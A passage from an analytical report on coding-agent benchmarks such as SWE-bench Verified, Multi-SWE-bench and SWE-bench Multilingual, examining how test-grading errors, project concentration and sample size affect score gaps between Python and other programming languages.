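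Another Django case is less clear. The issue asks for a change in how Django passes a database password to an external program, which accepts only text. The reference patch converts the password to text. The original test uses a text password, so 25 agents' patches without the conversion passed it. They fail the new test, which uses a numeric password. Yu and colleagues treat these patches as wrong, and converting the value is safer. But the issue, as they describe it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so another reviewer could call the new test too strict. The 20 percent figure depends on many judgements of this kind.

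### The same method in four languages

*UTBoost* covers only Python, but Yu and colleagues also applied their method to 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks in four languages. They chose tasks that at least one agent had passed. The table shows how many of these tasks had at least one previously accepted patch that the new tests rejected.

| Language | Tasks | Tasks with a newly rejected patch | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
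| Python | 65 | 49 | 75% |
| Go | 48 | 30 | 63% |
| JavaScript | 26 | 16 | 62% |
| TypeScript | 11 | 2 | 18% |

Python has the highest share, 19 points above the 56 percent for the other three languages combined, so the results don't support the idea that thin tests are more common in those languages. Chance would not usually produce a difference that large, but without TypeScript it shrinks to 13 points, which chance could explain.

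Several features of the method could favour Python. The model may write better tests in Python and so catch more errors. The software that finds untested lines also differs between languages. A task counts if any one patch fails, so tasks that many agents had passed have more chances to count. The paper doesn't give the number of patches for each language. It reports a manual search for over-strict new tests only for SWE-bench Verified, so some of the rejected patches in SWE-Bench Pro may be correct.

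Even so, this comes closest to a regrading experiment with Python as a control. If Python's official tests are less thorough, better tests would lower the Python scores and so narrow the gap between languages.

### Why the results can't be subtracted

The 38-point rise outside Python and the 15-point fall in Python measure different things, for the reasons shown in the table. Adding them therefore doesn't show that grading errors create a gap of about 53 points.

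| | Dobrovolskii and colleagues | *UTBoost* | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 63 repaired tasks in less common languages | SWE-bench Lite and Verified | SWE-bench Verified |
| Patches graded again | All, whether they had passed or failed | Only those that had passed | Only those that had passed |
| Possible change in score | Up or down | Down only | Down only |
| Average change | Up 38.1 points for Claude, 15.8 for Qwen | Down 0.7 points for 30 agents in SWE-bench Verified | Down 14.6 points for the same 30 agents |

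The Python studies couldn't find false rejections because they never rechecked patches that had failed. OpenAI's audit suggests that SWE-bench Verified still had many over-strict tests. Correcting them would raise scores, but neither Python study measured by how much. The tasks were also screened differently. OpenAI had already removed the Python tasks whose tests its annotators thought most unfair, whereas Dobrovolskii and colleagues deliberately kept such tasks and repaired them.

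Subtracting the old score from the new one can give a misleading comparison between languages, as an invented example shows. Suppose the tests in both Python and Haskell accept 60 percent of correct patches and 30 percent of wrong ones. An agent writes correct patches for 70 percent of tasks in each language, so it scores 51 percent in both. One team corrects only the false rejections in Haskell, and the score there rises to 79 percent. Another team corrects only the false acceptances in Python, and the score there falls to 42 percent. The changes differ by 37 points, although the original tests were equally accurate in both languages. If both teams had corrected both kinds of error, both scores would have been 70 percent.

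## What published scores by language can and cannot show

*Multi-SWE-bench*, published by ByteDance researchers in April 2025, reported a very wide gap between languages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running in OpenHands, the agent framework that gives the model its tools and instructions, resolved 52.2 percent of the Python tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 21.9 percent of the Java tasks, 7.5 percent of the Go tasks and 2.2 percent of the TypeScript tasks. Newer models score far higher, but these figures are still useful for working out how large a gap bad grading could produce.

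The paper gives three explanations: the tasks outside Python are harder, agents were built with Python in mind, and some languages are more complex.

There is good evidence that the agent framework affects scores. When the same model worked on the same TypeScript tasks in another framework, SWE-agent, its score rose from 2.2 to 11.2 percent, or from 5 tasks to 25. The tests were identical, so the framework made the difference. Kabir Khandpur notes that several open-source frameworks built for Python begin by using a syntax-parsing library to search for the bug. ByteDance's researchers also found a bug in their agent software that stopped some patches from applying, notably in Go. Part of the Go result therefore reflects that bug rather than the model's skill or the quality of the tests.

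Language complexity is a weaker explanation. When Khandpur ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Multilingual, the model resolved only 35 percent of the JavaScript and TypeScript tasks. It did best in Rust, at 58 percent, even though Rust has a much stricter compiler and the Rust fixes were longer on average.

### What the tests would have to reject

Harder tasks can't explain the whole gap either, because even among tasks that annotators rated easy, the resolved rate was 71.7 percent in Python and 11.4 percent in Go.

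The error model gives a rough limit on how much of this difference could come from grading. If the tests never accept a wrong patch, the resolved rate is s·p. If the agent is also equally good in both languages, the ratio of the two scores equals the ratio of the two values of s. That ratio is 11.4/71.7, or about 0.16, so Go's tests would have to reject about 84 percent of the correct patches that Python's tests would accept.

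False acceptances don't change this much. If Go's tests accepted some incorrect patches, they must have rejected even more correct ones. If Python's tests did, the agent was less capable than its score suggests, which slightly lowers the share of correct patches that Go's tests would have to reject. If f is 0.36, as follows from the work of Yu and colleagues, and Python's tests reject no correct patches, the agent's patches would be correct on 56 percent of the easy tasks. Go's tests would then have to reject 80 percent of the correct patches.

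A rejection rate that high is hard to believe after human review. Annotators had already removed the quarter of Go candidates whose tests they scored as poor. For the rate to be that high, they would have had to miss unfair tests in about five of every six tasks they kept. Even under the generous assumption that a quarter of the remaining Go tasks reject every correct patch, and that chance failures in the long test suites reject 18 percent of correct patches for the others, the Go score would fall from 71.7 to 44 percent, 33 points above the actual figure.

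Most of the gap on easy tasks therefore had other causes. One may be that different groups of annotators decided which tasks were easy in each language.

### One project can stand for a whole language

Most of the Go, TypeScript and JavaScript tasks in *Multi-SWE-bench* come from a single project per language. All but 31 of the Go tasks come from GitHub's command-line tool, so an agent that went from solving none of those 31 to solving all of them would raise its Go score by only 7 points.

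The effective number of projects measures this concentration. It is 1 divided by the probability that two tasks drawn at random, with replacement, come from the same project. Ten projects with equal numbers of tasks give 10, and a single project gives 1.

| Language subset | Tasks | Largest project | Effective number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-SWE-bench, Go | 428 | GitHub CLI (397) | 1.2 |
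| Multi-SWE-bench, TypeScript | 224 | Material UI (174) | 1.5 |
| Multi-SWE-bench, JavaScript | 356 | Svelte (272) | 1.6–1.7 |
| Multi-SWE-bench, C++ | 129 | nlohmann/json (55) | 3.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Python | 500 | Django (231) | 3.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Go | 42 | Caddy (14) | 4.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Rust | 43 | tokio (9) | 6.2 |

By this measure, the 42 Go tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual represent Go better than the 428 in Multi-SWE-bench, but a score from so few tasks is less precise.

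Concentration matters because agents' scores differ widely between projects in the same language. *Kozuchi Agent* (Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) reports results for each Python project in SWE-bench Verified. The agent, from Fujitsu, runs the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B eight times on each task and submits the patch that does best on the tests written in all eight runs. Among projects with at least 20 tasks, it resolved from 59 percent of tasks (Astropy) to 84 percent (scikit-learn). If a benchmark had only one project per language, a 25-point difference like this between projects would look like a difference between languages.

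The agent resolved 74.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified. The usual 95 percent interval, which treats every task as independent, runs from 70.8 to 78.4. Bahrami and colleagues also calculated an interval by repeatedly resampling whole projects, and it runs from 67.0 to 79.8. The effective number of projects for Go is only 1.2, too few for this method, so the Go score describes how well an agent works on GitHub's command-line tool.

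Scores for the same language also vary widely between benchmarks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 53.5 percent of the Java tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual, 32 points more than in *Multi-SWE-bench*. That difference is larger than the 30-point gap between its Python and Java scores within *Multi-SWE-bench*. The two evaluations used different frameworks, projects and screening.

Khandpur's results by project show that one repository can shift a language's score by several points, even in a more balanced set. Claude resolved 2 of the 14 tasks from the web server Caddy and 11 of the other 28 Go tasks. Its Go score was 31 percent, but would be 39 percent without Caddy. At least one Caddy task has an over-strict test, which checks the order of network addresses. If three of the 12 Caddy failures were false rejections, the Go score should have been 38 percent.

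Khandpur also read the logs of Claude's attempts and found that the agent took much the same mix of actions in successful and failed ones. He interprets this as a sign that the failures came from the limits of the model's ability. But the logs would also look similar if the tests had wrongly rejected correct patches, because the agent would have done the same work.

### Sixty tasks per language from one pipeline

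Badertdinov and colleagues removed several of these differences. They drew 60 random tasks in each of five languages from SWE-rebench V2, all produced by the same automated procedure. They ran each of seven models three times on every task, using the same simple framework, mini-SWE-agent. The table gives the resolved rate in percent for four of the models and the average for all seven.

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Rust | Go | Scala |
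|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.1 | 26.7 | 28.9 | 15.0 | 19.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 27.2 | 26.1 | 24.4 | 17.2 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.6 | 24.4 | 21.7 | 11.1 | 7.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.9 | 13.3 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 2.8 |
| Average of seven models | 24.0 | 23.7 | 21.1 | 13.2 | 8.8 |

On average, scores in Python and JavaScript do not differ. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9 points higher in Python, but GPT-5.2 scored 4 points higher in JavaScript. The samples are too small to support firm conclusions from either result. Claude's 95 percent interval runs from 24 to 48 percent in Python and from 16 to 37 percent in JavaScript, and the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 8 points.

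The gap between Python and Go is harder to attribute to chance. Claude's gap is 21 points, with a standard error of about 7, and six of the seven models scored lower in Go. But all seven attempted the same 60 tasks, and if many of those were broken or unusually hard, every model's score would be lower. The agreement between models therefore doesn't show that Go itself is difficult for them.

If grading alone caused Claude's gap, and Python's tests accepted every correct patch, Go's tests would have to reject 58 percent of correct patches. That is far less than 84 percent, and nobody had reviewed these tasks by hand. The unrepaired tests in Longtail-SWE seem to have rejected about the same share, though those tasks were a selected group. But the Python tasks came from the same pipeline as the Go tasks and probably have similar defects. If Python's tests rejected half of all correct patches,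 Go's would have to reject 79 percent. Grading could plausibly explain part of this gap, but it could explain all of it only if grading quality differed greatly between the two languages.

Over the three runs, Claude solved 36.7 percent of the Python tasks at least once, barely above its single-run average of 36.1 percent, so it solved nearly the same tasks each time. In Go, it averaged 15 percent per run but solved 25 percent at least once. In Rust, it averaged 29 percent and solved 38 percent at least once, slightly more than in Python. Flaky tests could cause this inconsistency outside Python, but so could a model that finds the right fix only some of the time. Grading each stored patch several times would distinguish these two causes.

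### A 43-point gap in Java

Wide gaps between languages still appear in 2026. Bahrami and colleagues ran the Fujitsu agent on the 128 Java tasks in Multi-SWE-bench, with the same model and sequence of steps as on Python tasks. It resolved 41 (32.0 percent), 43 points below its Python score.

Compared with other agents, however, it did about as well in Java as in Python. Its 32 percent in Java ranked fourth of 42 systems, and its 74.8 percent in Python ranked 12th of 135. It also made a similar number of calls to the model, with a median of 529 per Java task and 490 per Python task. The low Java score therefore comes mostly from something that affects nearly every system, whether the Java tasks, their grading or the language.

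Much of the gap comes from Logstash, a tool for collecting and processing log data, which supplies 38 of the 128 Java tasks. The Fujitsu agent solved none of the 38, and for 32 of them no other listed system succeeded either. The agent scored 46 percent on the remaining 90 tasks, which would reduce the gap to 29 points. Leaving out a project where an agent scored zero always raises its score, so the 46 percent is not a corrected score. But the 32 tasks that no system solved are worth checking, and running the developers' fix on each would quickly show how many have a broken grader.

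The paper also lists three kinds of Java failure that never occurred in Python. Judging by their labels, these are cases where the grader found no test results after the patch (25 percent), the agent's own report was valid but the leaderboard did not count the task as resolved (9 percent), or the pattern of test results was abnormal (6 percent). If these are shares of the 87 unresolved tasks, as in the paper's Python breakdown, they cover about 35 tasks. If every one of those patches was correct, the Java score would be 59 percent, still 15 points below Python. If they are shares of all 128 tasks, the same assumption would give a Java score of 72 percent, close to Python's.

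Both figures are upper limits, because test results can also be missing when the agent's patch broke the build. They still show how much depends on failures that someone could investigate one by one.

Stanford's AIMS lab hosts a table of per-task *Multi-SWE-bench* verdicts for more than 39 submissions. Researchers could use such verdicts to recalculate scores without tasks that fail a check. For example, Kusama and colleagues removed 17 Java tasks after running the developers' tests. If the Fujitsu agent failed all 17, removing them would raise its Java score by 5 points.

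### How the gap narrowed on SWE-bench Multilingual

The gap between Claude models' scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual has narrowed from 20 points to a few. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 63 percent of SWE-bench Verified and 43 percent of SWE-bench Multilingual. Wizwand's *Coding on SWE-bench Multilingual* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 77.5 percent in February 2026, using OpenHands. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* gives the model's SWE-bench Verified score as 80.9 percent, from Anthropic's own announcement. The difference is 3.4 points, with a standard error of about 3, and the two scores may come from different frameworks.

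Later models score close to the maximum on both benchmarks. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card, gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 95.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified in June 2026. A later version, Claude Fable 5.2, reached 96.6 percent on the multilingual tasks in November 2026, according to LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multilingual*, which also takes its figure from Anthropic. Because the scores come from different versions of the model, the difference between them doesn't measure a language gap. Still, with both scores this high, a large gap between Python and the other languages as a whole is unlikely.

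Multi-SWE-bench looks much harder. In May 2026, the top model on its page on the site LLM Stats was MiniMax M2.7, at 52.7 percent, but the page listed only six models. The size of the gap in 2026 therefore depends heavily on which benchmark represents the other languages.

An overall multilingual score can also hide a gap in one language. A score of 96.6 percent leaves about 10 of the 300 tasks unsolved. If those tasks were spread evenly across the languages, each language's score would drop by a few points. If all 10 were in Java, Java's score would be 77 percent and every other language's would be 100 percent.

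### Small gaps can come from a handful of tasks

A few broken tasks can noticeably lower a language's score in SWE-bench Multilingual because each language has so few tasks. Most have about 43, according to the SWE-bench website, so each task is worth 2.3 percentage points and three broken ones can lower a score by 7. C++ has only 12, so a single broken task can lower its score by 8.

The random selection of tasks adds more uncertainty. A score of 50 percent has a standard error of 7.6 points on 43 tasks and 14.4 points on 12. In Khandpur's results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores ranged from 29 to 58 percent across the seven language groups. If the tasks were independent, the probability of a spread this wide arising by chance would be about 3 percent, based on a chi-square test. Many tasks share a project, so they aren't fully independent, and the true probability is higher.

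The next table applies the earlier calculation to several published gaps. For grading alone to explain a gap, the other tests would have to reject some of the correct patches that Python's tests would accept. The last column gives the share they would have to reject. The calculation assumes that the agent is equally good on both sets of tasks and that no wrong patches pass.

| Agent and comparison | Python | Other | Gap in points | Rejections needed |
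|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, TypeScript in Multi-SWE-bench | 52.2% | 2.2% | 50.0 | 96% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Go in Multi-SWE-bench | 52.2% | 7.5% | 44.7 | 86% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Java in Multi-SWE-bench | 52.2% | 21.9% | 30.3 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Go in SWE-rebench V2 | 36.1% | 15.0% | 21.1 | 58% |
| Fujitsu agent, Java in Multi-SWE-bench | 74.8% | 32.0% | 42.8 | 57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, SWE-bench Multilingual | 63% | 43% | 20 | 32% |
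| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Multilingual | 80.9% | 77.5% | 3.4 | 4% |

About one extra false rejection for every 24 correct patches would be enough to account for the last row. Reviewers have found serious defects at several times that rate in nearly every benchmark they have examined, including the Python ones, so a 4 percent difference between two benchmarks would be unremarkable.

In the error model, false rejections lower the scores of strong agents more. If 7 percent of the tasks in one language reject every correct patch, an agent that can solve a fifth of all tasks loses about 1.4 percentage points, and one that can solve every task loses 7. As agents improve, their skill can also differ less between languages, so broken tasks can account for more of the remaining gap in scores.

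Defective tasks don't always stop a strong agent, however. Wang and colleagues found that the pull request and the issue didn't match in 24 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual, or about 73 of the 300. Claude Fable 5.2 failed only about 10 tasks, so it must have passed at least 63 of the mismatched ones. As with the defective Python tasks, the model may have guessed or remembered what the issues left out. With so few failures, a reviewer could read every failed patch in a day or two and decide which were wrong, instead of estimating the error rate from a sample.
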